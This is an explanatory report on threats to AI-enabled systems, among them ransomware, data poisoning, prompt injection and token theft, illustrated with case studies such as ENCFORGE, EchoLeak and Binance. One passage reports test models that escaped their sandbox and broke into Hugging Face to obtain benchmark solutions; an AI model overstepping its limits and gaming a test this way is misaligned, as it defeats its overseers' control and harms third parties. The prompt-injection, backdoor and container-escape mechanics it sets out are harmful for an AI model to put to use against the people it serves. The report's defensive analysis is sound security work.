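# Ransomware, data compromise and other cyber threats to AI-enabled systems: how they work and how agencies rank them

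## What can an attacker lock, steal or alter in an AI system?

An AI-enabled system is a product or service that uses a trained model for part of its work, such as a chatbot, fraud filter or coding assistant, together with its data, software, hardware and connections. These systems run on ordinary computers, so they face decades-old threats such as ransomware and data theft. Attackers can also target the model by tampering with its training data or inserting instructions into the text it processes. Security agencies, the public bodies that assess cyber threats and advise on them, rank these threats in periodic reports called threat landscapes. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), published the latest one for the EU. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA do similar work.

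### An example deployment

A hypothetical insurance company gives its claims handlers an assistant that answers questions about policy terms, looks up claims, drafts letters and sends email. To build it, the company downloaded a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm had trained on text from across the internet. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, on 30,000 of its own old claims letters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this division of labour as common. A weakness in one foundation model can therefore turn up in many companies' products.

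The old letters are the company's training data. Training produced a set of large files holding the model weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Every few hours during training, the software also saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Policy terms change too often to train into the model, so the company keeps them in a vector index, a searchable store that holds documents as numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search can find the right clause even when the handler uses different words from the policy.

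Suppose a handler asks whether the household policy covers a burst pipe in a holiday home. The serving software, the program that runs the model and connects it to everything else, searches the vector index for the closest passages. It combines them with the handler's question and the system prompt, a standing instruction from the developers ("You assist claims handlers. Never promise a payment."), and sends everything to the model as one long piece of text. The model answers, and the software saves the exchange in a chat log. If the answer includes a request for an action, such as sending a letter, the software carries it out through an account that the company opened for the assistant. To use the account, it presents an access key, a secret string that works as a password between programs.

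Serving software tends to store keys in one place. For example, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), an analysis for the security company Sysdig, describes Langflow, a widely used tool for building such assistants. A Langflow installation often holds keys for model providers, cloud credentials and connections to vector databases, so a break-in can give an attacker access to several other systems.

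### Three kinds of harm

Security engineers sort harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. Integrity means that data and software stay as their owner intended and that the software behaves as intended. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Stealing damages confidentiality, altering damages integrity and locking damages availability.

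| Part of the assistant | Confidentiality: an outsider reads or copies it | Integrity: an outsider alters it | Availability: the company cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customers' names, addresses and claims leak | The next training run teaches the model the attacker's examples | The assistant keeps working, but the company cannot retrain or repair it |
| Weights and checkpoints | The outsider can run a private copy and probe it for memorised letters | Answers change, perhaps only when a trigger phrase appears | The assistant fails when the software next loads the files |
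| Vector index | Internal documents leak | The assistant presents a false clause as company policy | Answers lose their link to current policy terms |
| System prompt | The company's rules leak, with any secrets the developers wrote into them | One changed line affects every answer | The assistant runs without its rules until someone restores them |
| Chat logs | Everything that staff typed leaks | The attacker can erase traces of the attack | Investigators cannot reconstruct what happened |
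| Access keys | The outsider can pose as the assistant | Changed permissions let the assistant reach systems it should not | The assistant loses contact with mail and claims records |
| Serving software | Questions, answers and keys leak as they pass through | The software can change answers after the model has produced them | Nobody can use the assistant |
| Accounts | The mailbox and claims records lie open | Letters go out and records change in the company's name | The assistant can answer but cannot act |

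The delays in the last column vary widely. Staff would notice a crash of the serving software within minutes, but they might discover the loss of the training data only months later, when someone tries to retrain the model. An attack on one item in the table can also expose others. An attacker who gets into the serving software will probably find the keys, which give access to the accounts.

Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same scheme for generative AI, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. They add a fourth aim, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets round the restrictions the owner has put on a model's outputs. One such attack is a jailbreak, in which the attacker words a request so that the model produces something it would normally refuse. If a stranger got the insurer's assistant to write scam letters to pensioners, the attack would harm people outside the company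 without leaking any files or stopping any service.

### The main attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key, for which the attacker demands payment. Against the insurer, it could lock the weights, the vector index and the training letters at once if they are all on the same storage. Ransomware made specifically for model files already exists. In double extortion, the attacker encrypts the data and also threatens to publish a stolen copy. A good backup lets the victim restore the encrypted data but doesn't prevent the attacker from publishing the stolen copy.

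Data compromise is the unauthorised reading, copying or alteration of data, including a model's training data and weights. The term is deliberately broad because an intruder who gets into a folder can often do all three. Data compromise also overlaps with ransomware. An older list on ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page lists ransomware, threats against data and threats against availability separately, but a single double-extortion attack on the insurer would fit all three categories.

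Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from or consults so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might add letters to the insurer's training set in which every claim from a certain repair firm gets approved. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term to control of training data, and treat tampering with documents a model fetches while running as a separate capability. The wider sense is more useful for the insurer because someone who can edit the company's shared folders may be able to corrupt both the training letters and the policy documents behind the vector index. Changes to the policy documents take effect without retraining.

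In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The standard example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. The insurer is exposed to indirect injection every time a handler asks the assistant to summarise a claimant's letter.

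The same document can contain both poisoning and injection. Poisoning misleads the assistant about a fact, for example through a false clause in the vector index ("holiday homes have unlimited cover"), while injection gives it a command, such as to forward the customer's file to an outside address.

A distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic from many machines until it fails, but doesn't steal or alter anything. AI-enabled systems have an additional weakness because each answer takes a lot of computation, and Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that work by increasing the computation a model has to do. A modest number of very demanding questions could slow the insurer's assistant, even though the same number of visits to the insurer's website would have no noticeable effect.

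### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Threat, vulnerability and risk mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm, such as a criminal group encrypting the insurer's storage. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let it happen, such as an unpatched flaw in the serving software. Risk combines the two with the consequences. Vassilev and colleagues, following NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risk, define it as a measure of how much a possible event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be.

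In its simplest form the sum is

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{loss}.$$

Suppose the insurer expects a DDoS attack every second year, at a cost of €10,000 in lost work, and a ransomware attack once in twenty years, at a cost of €2 million. The expected loss per year is 0.5 × €10,000 = €5,000 for DDoS and 0.05 × €2,000,000 = €100,000 for ransomware. DDoS attacks happen ten times as often but carry a twentieth of the risk. These figures are made up, and real probabilities are much harder to come by, but the example shows why a table of the most frequent threats can't be used as a table of the largest risks. An agency also can't work out the loss for a company whose systems it has never seen. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the application.

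### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

An attack on AI targets any part of an AI-enabled system listed in the table above. In an attack with AI, the attacker uses AI as a tool against any target, including a company that has never bought an AI product. A phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file) is an attack with AI if a model wrote it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the attack would continue if the insurer switched off its assistant. Prompt injection against the assistant would stop, but AI-written phishing emails would keep coming.

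Some official guidance distinguishes attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. NIST describes the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) as having three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

Threat reports and the news coverage of them often blur the difference between attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) puts everything about AI into one short section. That section covers attacks made with AI, such as phishing emails and deepfakes, alongside attacks on AI, such as poisoned models on public hosting sites and a critical flaw in Langflow. It also covers fake websites that imitate popular AI products to spread malicious software, where AI is only the bait. In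 the executive summary, one sentence lists jailbroken models, synthetic media and model poisoning together as techniques that make attackers more effective, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that all three endanger a company's own model. A headline such as Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) concerns attackers' tools and is not, on its own, evidence that anyone is attacking companies' AI systems.

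Boutemeur and colleagues write that, on the publicly available evidence, misuse of AI tools happens more often than direct attempts to compromise AI systems. That is plausible, though public evidence is probably somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because phishing emails reach millions of people, while a poisoned model may be in use for a long time before anyone suspects it.

A single incident can also fall into both categories. Clark describes an intrusion into a server for building AI applications. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, appears to have run the attack. Jailbreaks also belong in both categories, since a criminal may break the restrictions on one company's model to use it against somebody else.

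### Which parts are ordinary IT

Much of the insurer's table lists ordinary IT assets that a security engineer would have recognized twenty years ago, such as access keys, accounts, chat logs and serving software. The training data is also an ordinary asset as long as it is only a folder of letters. The model's weights, when stored on disk, are files that an intruder can copy, encrypt or delete and that the company can back up. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI is software and inherits many of the weaknesses of the software supply chain, including its dependence on third-party components.

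Nobody can find a behaviour an attacker has planted by reading a model's billions of weights, whereas a programmer reading source code has a fair chance of spotting a malicious line. Vassilev and colleagues write that conventional scanning of model files catches some problems, but that poisoned models require new detection methods. They also cite research in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, survived later fine-tuning by the model's users. The insurer could therefore have downloaded a backdoor along with its foundation model, and training on 30,000 letters would not necessarily have removed it.

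Models can also leak data during normal use. The insurer's claims database checks permissions before it releases a record, but a model that has memorised part of a letter may reproduce that text for anyone who asks in the right way. The weights don't store the text as a separate record, so the insurer can't set a permission on it.

Prompt injection works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. David C contrasts it with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. A database can handle commands and data separately, so developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries that never treat what a visitor types as a command. A language model takes in both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking untrusted text or training the model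 to give it less weight, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix it as completely as they fixed SQL injection.

He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can trick into acting for them. Older programs of this kind could be fixed, but he thinks language models are confusable by nature. The damage depends on what the developers have connected to the model. If the insurer's assistant could only answer questions, a malicious claimant's letter might make it write a wrong summary. But it can also send email and open claims records, so the company has to plan for the worst the claimant could do with direct access to both.

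## How does ransomware damage an AI system, and has it happened?

Ransomware can put the insurer's assistant out of service by attacking the files and machines that the model needs. Unlike prompt injection, it doesn't have to fool the model. Criminals have written ransomware that specifically looks for model files. In July 2026 one of them ran it on a live server, but the published evidence doesn't show that it destroyed anyone's model.

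### The stages of an attack

An attacker first needs a way in, such as a phishing email or an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing program. AI projects tend to add internet-facing programs. The weak point may be a tool that researchers use to run experiments when training models, or the software that serves models to users, which has to accept outside traffic. Clark (2026) notes in *JADEPUFFER* that teams often set up Langflow servers quickly and without network controls.

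Once inside, the attacker looks for passwords and access keys, like those in the insurer's serving software. On a training server, the keys are likely to give access to the stored training data and the cloud account billed for the computing.

The attacker can use those credentials to spread to other machines, which security engineers call lateral movement. The most valuable target is usually shared storage. Many companies, for example, use a storage program called MinIO to keep application data, backups and models. An attacker who gets into such a store can encrypt both a model and its backup.

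The effect of the encryption depends on what the system was doing. A training run that loses its checkpoints has to go back to the last surviving copy. If the training data is gone too, the company can't restart training from scratch. A model that is already answering questions may keep working until the next restart, because the serving software has loaded its weights into memory.

Finally, the attackers demand a ransom. A victim with a clean copy of its files has little reason to pay for a decryption key, so many groups use double extortion, in which they also threaten to publish stolen data.

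### Ordinary ransomware and the June attack

Ransomware can disable an AI service without targeting the AI. If it encrypts an insurer's claims database, the model behind the insurer's claims assistant still runs but can't look up a claim. If it encrypts the login service, claims handlers can't reach the assistant. The IT department may also disconnect the whole network to stop the attack from spreading, which takes the assistant down even if its files are intact. Renting a model from an outside provider keeps the weights out of reach of an attack on the insurer, but the assistant still needs the insurer's database, login service and network. An attack on the provider could stop the assistants of all its customers at once.

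A documented attack from late June 2026 comes close to this. An intruder broke into a Langflow server and used it to reach a separate database server. Sysdig calls the attack's operator JADEPUFFER. The intruder got in through a flaw that let anyone who could reach the Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, according to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, so the server was more than a year behind on its updates.

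The intruder collected keys from the Langflow server, then logged in to the database server with an administrator's password. Clark doesn't know where that password came from. The intruder encrypted 1,342 configuration items there, the settings a company's programs use to find one another and to run. The intruder deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. The attack code generated the encryption key at random, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying.

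In the June attack, the intruder used an AI tool to get in and carry out ordinary extortion, and wasn't after a model. Any AI service that relied on those settings would have failed along with everything else, but Clark names no such service, so the attack only suggests what the damage would do to an AI assistant.

### ENCFORGE and the July attack

In July the same operator returned to the same Langflow server with a new program, ENCFORGE. Clark links the two attacks mainly because both ransom notes give the same email address.

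The attacker searched for credentials again, then tried to download ENCFORGE and failed. Langflow was running inside a container, a closed-off compartment that separates one program from the rest of the machine. Over five minutes and 24 seconds, the attacker wrote and corrected six scripts until one escaped the container. The escape worked because the container had access to the software that manages all the containers on the machine, and controlling that software gives an attacker control of the whole machine. Langflow doesn't need this access, so its owners can remove that access.

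The attacker first ran ENCFORGE in a trial mode that only scans for files, then ran it live and counted the locked files. Sysdig hasn't published the count. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the evidence establishes that the attacker tried to encrypt files, but not how many model or dataset files the attacker encrypted.

ENCFORGE targets files by extension, using a list of about 180. Clark names 22 that are used for AI models or data, including PyTorch checkpoints, SafeTensors and GGUF (two common formats for weights), FAISS vector indexes, and Parquet and Arrow, which many teams use for training sets. Ransomware that targeted only office documents would miss all of these files.

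ENCFORGE is best read as a broad file encryptor whose developer deliberately included AI files. Clark's claim that it was designed for AI environments, and is not a general-purpose encryptor adapted to them, is probably too strong. The 22 extensions are about an eighth of the list, and some, such as Parquet, are just as common in ordinary data analysis. The program also contains Windows code that closes Outlook and Word, which have little to do with training models. However, its built-in help gives two kinds of AI file as examples of what an attacker might add to the list, and the developer of a general-purpose program would be unlikely to think of those first.

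ENCFORGE also corrects the June mistake with the key. It encrypts the files with a new key for each run, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt the files. A victim who paid could get them back if the attacker had kept the private key and was willing to use it. To save time, the program encrypts only parts of each file, which is enough to make the file useless. This saves the most time on very large files, and model weights are among the largest files that most companies have. The program also shuts down other programs that have the files open, so an AI service reading them would stop immediately.

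Clark found no sign that the attacker had copied data out in bulk. ENCFORGE contains no code to send data over a network, and he saw no leak site, where extortion groups publish stolen files. A good backup would therefore remove most of the attacker's leverage, unlike in double extortion. The June evidence is less clear because Sysdig couldn't verify a comment in the attack code that the attacker had already saved the victim's data elsewhere. In both attacks the operator collected keys and passwords, so a victim would have to replace those even after restoring every file.

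Clark advises Langflow users to install version 1.3.0 or later, which fixes the flaw that JADEPUFFER used. The Hacker News recommends at least version 1.9.1, because CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws as exploited and 1.3.0 fixes neither.

### How much did an AI agent do?

Sysdig calls the June attack the first documented case of agentic ransomware, in which an AI agent ran the extortion from start to finish. The attacker's code was full of comments explaining in plain language the purpose of each step, including which databases offered the best return. Language models write such comments by default, but people seldom add them to throwaway commands. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could still have approved each piece before it ran.

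The attacker's speed is harder to attribute to a person using a coding assistant. When a login failed in June, the attacker sent a working 15-line correction 31 seconds later. A person with an assistant might manage that once, but Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code, and the attacker kept making quick corrections that fitted the particular error. The six scripts in July followed the same pattern.

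The most convincing evidence came from bait that Clark's team had planted. In an August interview for the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), he explained that they had hidden the locations of resources in paragraphs of prose, which they encoded and sometimes wrote in rare languages. A conventional script can't extract a location from such text, but the attacker's software went to the hidden locations, so something had read and understood the paragraphs. The trick resembles an indirect prompt injection against the attacker, although Clark avoids the term because his team wasn't running commands on anyone else's system.

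A human still chose the victim and set up the servers for the attack, Clark says in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The administrator's password also suggests human preparation, since the agent didn't find it during the intrusion. So "end to end" describes only the intrusion, not the planning.

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who compares the operator to an amateur. Walton points to the lost key and the lack of the operator's own Bitcoin address. The address in the June note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. But it's also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Sysdig can't tell whether the operator controls it.

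For companies that run AI systems, the agent's general knowledge may matter more than its speed. Clark said that it looked for MinIO, which he didn't know well at the time, and for Ray, a program that spreads AI computations over many machines. The agent could try to exploit such tools straight away, while a human extortionist who didn't know them would have to read about them first. The agent also made many failed attempts that a monitoring system could have detected. Crystal Morin, Clark's colleague, said in the same interview that the agent took about 30 minutes to attack and destroy the database in June, which she thinks is long enough for defenders to step in.

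### Decoy or victim?

The Langflow server was very likely a honeypot, a decoy that its owner exposes on purpose to record what attackers do. Clark doesn't use the word, but his team had planted text on the server. In his account of the June attack, he also writes that the attacker saved a stolen file "inside the jail", a term for a closed-off environment, where Sysdig logged it. The server was still online with the same flaw after Sysdig had published a detailed description of the first break-in, by which time a real owner would have had every reason to fix it.

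In the podcast interview, Clark added that no models were accessible from the system, so the only documented live run of ENCFORGE probably took place on a decoy that had no models to encrypt. His July 1 account does list a storage area for machine-learning files among the attacker's finds, but that may have been part of the decoy. Some later descriptions don't mention that no models were accessible. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the harm as "realized, not hypothetical" and treats the encryption of model files as fact.

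The database server in the June attack probably belonged to a real victim. Clark describes it as a separate production server, and the code he reproduces includes the blacked-out names of customer databases. He hasn't identified the owner, and his account relies on what Sysdig captured at the Langflow server, so no outsider can confirm the losses.

Most other accounts of JADEPUFFER rely on Sysdig. WatchGuard's *JADEPUFFER*, an entry in the security company's ransomware catalogue, credits Sysdig's research with most of what is known. In August, ZeroFox took its facts from Sysdig and the press, and hadn't seen another group copy the attack. The Hacker News asked Sysdig about the scale of the campaign but had no answer when it published. Sysdig has released digital fingerprints of ENCFORGE and a rule for detecting it, so other companies can at least look for it. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits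 European Schools* described a ransomware attack run partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. That case makes Sysdig's account of the agent more believable but provides no evidence about ENCFORGE.

Sysdig also has a commercial reason to alarm its readers, because it sells security software for cloud systems. The page with Clark's ENCFORGE article advertises Falco Feeds, which supplies detection rules, and the article mentions that Sysdig maintains rules against this kind of attack for users of its main product, Sysdig Secure. The technical description is probably sound, because a competitor could examine ENCFORGE and embarrass Sysdig by finding something different. The claims about what an attack would cost a victim deserve more suspicion, because no competitor can check them by examining the program.

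### Can a company restore an encrypted model?

A company can replace encrypted model files if it has an intact copy of the weights, which works exactly as well as the original. Near the start of his ENCFORGE article, Clark writes that encrypted model files "cannot be restored after they are wiped", but in the conclusion he writes only that they "often cannot" be restored. Only the weaker claim is defensible, and Clark himself explains that a backup returns a company to the state of its last copy and recommends keeping copies offline.

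A victim with a backup loses the work done since the last copy, which Clark thinks can amount to weeks or months of training and data preparation. That may well be right for a model still in development. But the insurer's finished model doesn't change between training runs, so one good copy made on the day it went into service would be enough. This makes the model easier to back up than the claims database, which changes every minute. The insurer could also download the foundation model again and, if the policy documents survived, rebuild the vector index from them.

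Ransomware does much more damage to a company that keeps its only copies of its weights and training data on the same machine. The company would have to go back to the foundation model and reconstruct its data before it could retrain. Clark writes that keeping both on one machine is common, but gives no figures.

He estimates that rebuilding a model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. The estimate is for a "representative" fine-tuned model that is ready for business use, and it rests on the current price of renting computing power and on engineers' time. In outline, the sum is

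$$\text{cost} = (\text{training runs} \times \text{computing cost per run}) + (\text{hours} \times \text{hourly rate}).$$

Clark doesn't publish the number of runs, the hours or the size of the model, so nobody can check the result. He writes that the hardware cost of a single run is fairly modest, and that costs build up through repeated experiments and the labour of managing them. He is also inconsistent about the upper end. He first writes that training one model can cost "upwards of $500,000", but later in the article gives that figure as the top of the range. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast interview, he called up to $500,000 a "very safe estimate" for a medium-sized model.

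A bigger problem with using the figure as the cost of an attack is that it seems to cover developing the model from the beginning, including failed experiments that a victim may not have to repeat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurer originally needed four training runs at €3,000 each and 800 hours of work at €90 an hour, for a total of €84,000, most of it labour. If the training letters, the scripts and the engineers' notes all survive, the team can go straight to the settings that worked, and one run and 100 hours of work would cost €12,000. The saving depends on files that are far smaller than the weights and much easier to copy.

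The estimate could also be too low. It covers only the direct cost of recovering one model, so it leaves out business lost while the service is down. A company with six specialised models on the same storage could lose all six in a single run of ENCFORGE. The range is useful as a rough warning to companies with no backups, but it isn't a forecast of what a typical victim would pay.

### LunaLock and the threat to train AI on stolen art

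An extortion group can also use AI training as a threat against a victim that has no AI system. Around August 30, 2025, a group called LunaLock broke into Artists/Clients, a website that held artwork commissioned from artists. Çelebi (2025), in *LunaLock ransomware hits artists/clients with AI training threat*, reports that the group posted a message on the site's homepage saying it had encrypted all the files. It demanded at least $50,000 in Bitcoin or Monero and threatened, if the site didn't pay, to leak the stolen files and personal data and submit all the artwork to AI companies for training. Tammy Harper, a security researcher, identified this as the first known case of a ransomware group making such a threat.

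This was double extortion with an extra threat, which is weaker than it sounds because LunaLock couldn't make any AI company accept the pictures. Çelebi mentions that the group could instead put the art in an open database, where programs that collect training data might find it. But the group was already threatening to publish the stolen files, and that could have much the same result.

The threat was probably aimed more at the artists whose work was on the site. Many artists object strongly to AI companies training on their work without permission, and they could press the site's owners to pay. Training would also be hard to undo, because nobody can simply delete a picture from a trained model the way a website can take down a leaked one. When Çelebi wrote on September 5, the site was offline and its owners had made no public statement.

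## How are data and models stolen from AI systems?

Thieves may copy an AI-enabled system's data from the machines that store and prepare it, or through a connected service that already has access. They can also extract data through the model, by tricking an assistant into disclosing what it can read or by recovering text the model memorised in training. Restoring a backup, which can recover encrypted files, doesn't make stolen data secret again.

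### The malicious dataset at Hugging Face

Before a model can use data, a program has to open and convert it. That program is an attractive target because it handles files from strangers and often holds keys to the company's storage. At the insurer, it would be the program that reads claimants' attachments.

In July 2026 an intruder used a program of this kind to break into Hugging Face, a website where companies and researchers publish models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the site's processing software to run the intruder's code on one of its machines. The intruder then took full control of it, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters, or groups of connected machines, over a weekend. The disclosure describes both flaws as ways to run code. According to a later, more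 detailed timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, only one flaw let the intruder run code, and the other exposed files on the machine, including its secrets and access tokens.

When Hugging Face published its first account, it knew that the intruder was an AI agent but not which model the agent used. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold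 the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or one every 22 seconds on average. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. It also read some records of searches on the site. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The agent's narrow goal probably explains this limited access better than the site's defences do, since a criminal with credentials for several clusters would have looked for something to sell.

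This is one of the best-documented thefts from an AI company. The victim and the company whose models carried it out have both published accounts, which agree on the main events. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside server that the agent had used as a base.

Opening strangers' datasets on a machine with nothing worth stealing would have been the most effective defence. The agent could still have used the same flaws to take control of that machine, but it would have found almost nothing there. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar conclusion: once the agent could run code, exposed credentials made most of the rest of the attack possible. It recommends giving each program only the access it needs, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching for unusual activity in machine accounts. Hugging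 Face has closed both flaws and replaced the affected credentials. It has also changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend helped the intruder.

Safety filters hampered the investigation, a problem other victims may share. Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to other companies' commercial models, but the filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

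### Access tokens from Salesloft Drift

An attacker can get into a company's systems through an outside service that already has access to them. When a company connects an AI product to its customer records, the record system issues an OAuth token, a secret string that lets one program access another. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that someone who steals the token can use it without a password or a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The theft is hard to notice because the thief's access looks like that of a program the company has approved.

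In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to sales teams, to get into Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce's software stores customer records for many companies, and the thieves exported large volumes of data. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks the thieves as UNC6395, dates the campaign from August 8 to at least August 18. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

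The campaign was also wider than it first appeared. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the thieves targeted tokens for other products connected to Drift, and that Google advised customers to treat all of those tokens as compromised. The stolen Salesforce data could also give the thieves access to other systems. Rapid7 reports that it included passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Secrets like these probably end up in customer records because people paste them into support requests.

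The same theft would have worked against a connected calendar program, because it didn't depend on tricking the chat agent. AI makes the problem worse mainly by giving companies a reason to connect more systems. An assistant with access to only one folder isn't much use, so companies tend to give it access to mail, customer records and shared documents all at once.

Drift's customers couldn't have protected the tokens that Salesloft held for them, but they could have limited what each token opened, accepted it only from Salesloft's network addresses, and deleted unused connections. They could also have kept passwords out of their customer records. After the theft, Google told them to review every service connected to Drift, replace each one's credentials and search the connected systems for signs of an intruder, which is a lot of work for a company that has no list of its connections.

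### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An AI tool inside the company can give an intruder the same kind of help. On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. They were after money, not data, but one step in the theft went through an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters story with the sum in Singapore dollars, summarises Binance's own report. The operation began in June. The attackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's computer. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that they also used a tampered developer tool and Binance's internal AI tool. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34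 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the attackers used the AI tool to reach the systems that control the exchange's wallets. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first withdrawal, while Binance was trying to shut them out.

The hijacked tool was arguably the only new element in the attack, since fake interviews and tampered software are old methods that don't require AI.

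It is less clear how new the tool itself was. Large companies have long had programs with great power over their other systems, such as those that install updates on every machine, and intruders have long tried to take them over. With an AI tool, though, an intruder can ask for what they want in ordinary language without first learning how the company's systems fit together. They may not need prompt injection, because someone who controls an engineer's computer can type requests as that engineer, and the tool has no obvious way of detecting this.

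The natural defence is to give an AI tool no more access than the person using it has, and to require a second person to approve anything irreversible on a separate device. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that after the theft Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. Those measures should lock out those attackers, but they don't by themselves reduce what another intruder could do with the tool.

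### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Prompt injection can let an outsider access private data without stealing a credential or controlling anyone's computer. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public on June 11.

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could read both a user's private data and text from outsiders. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended form of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen other products. In the basic form, hidden instructions make the model fetch private data and put it into the address of a web link. When someone clicks the link, the attacker's server records the address, including the data.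 EchoLeak was worse because it was a "zero-click" attack. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the data could leave without the user doing anything.

No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft says attackers didn't access any user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. In the public record of the flaw, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, CISA rated the possible technical impact as "total" and judged that attackers could automate the attack, but listed exploitation as "none".

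That rating is good evidence but not conclusive. CISA made it on June 14, three days after the flaw became public. Copilot also runs on Microsoft's servers, so hardly anyone except Microsoft could have looked for earlier attacks. Still, EchoLeak is best treated as a serious flaw that researchers found before attackers did. SecurityWeek's headline says the attack "enabled theft", which readers could easily mistake for news of a breach.

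Because the assistant ran on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft could repair the flaw for all its customers at once. A company that builds its own assistant has to find and fix such flaws itself. Willison suggests looking for what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. A system with all three is open to this kind of theft, and removing any one of them stops it.

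The insurer's assistant has all three, since it opens claims records, reads claimants' letters and sends email. The developers might first restrict what it can send out, by having the serving software strip links and images that point to outside addresses and by allowing email only to addresses already on file. But a malicious claimant's address is on file, so they would also have to limit the private data, for example by letting the assistant open only the claim that the letter is about. An injected instruction could then make the assistant send the claimant little more than their own file. Neither measure depends on the model recognising a malicious instruction, which is useful because David C doubts that anyone will make models reliable at it.

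### What a model gives away about its training data

Some private data is in the model itself. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce text from its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to work out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, for example, confirming that someone's record was in the data would reveal the diagnosis. Neither attack requires breaking into the system, and both can look like normal use.

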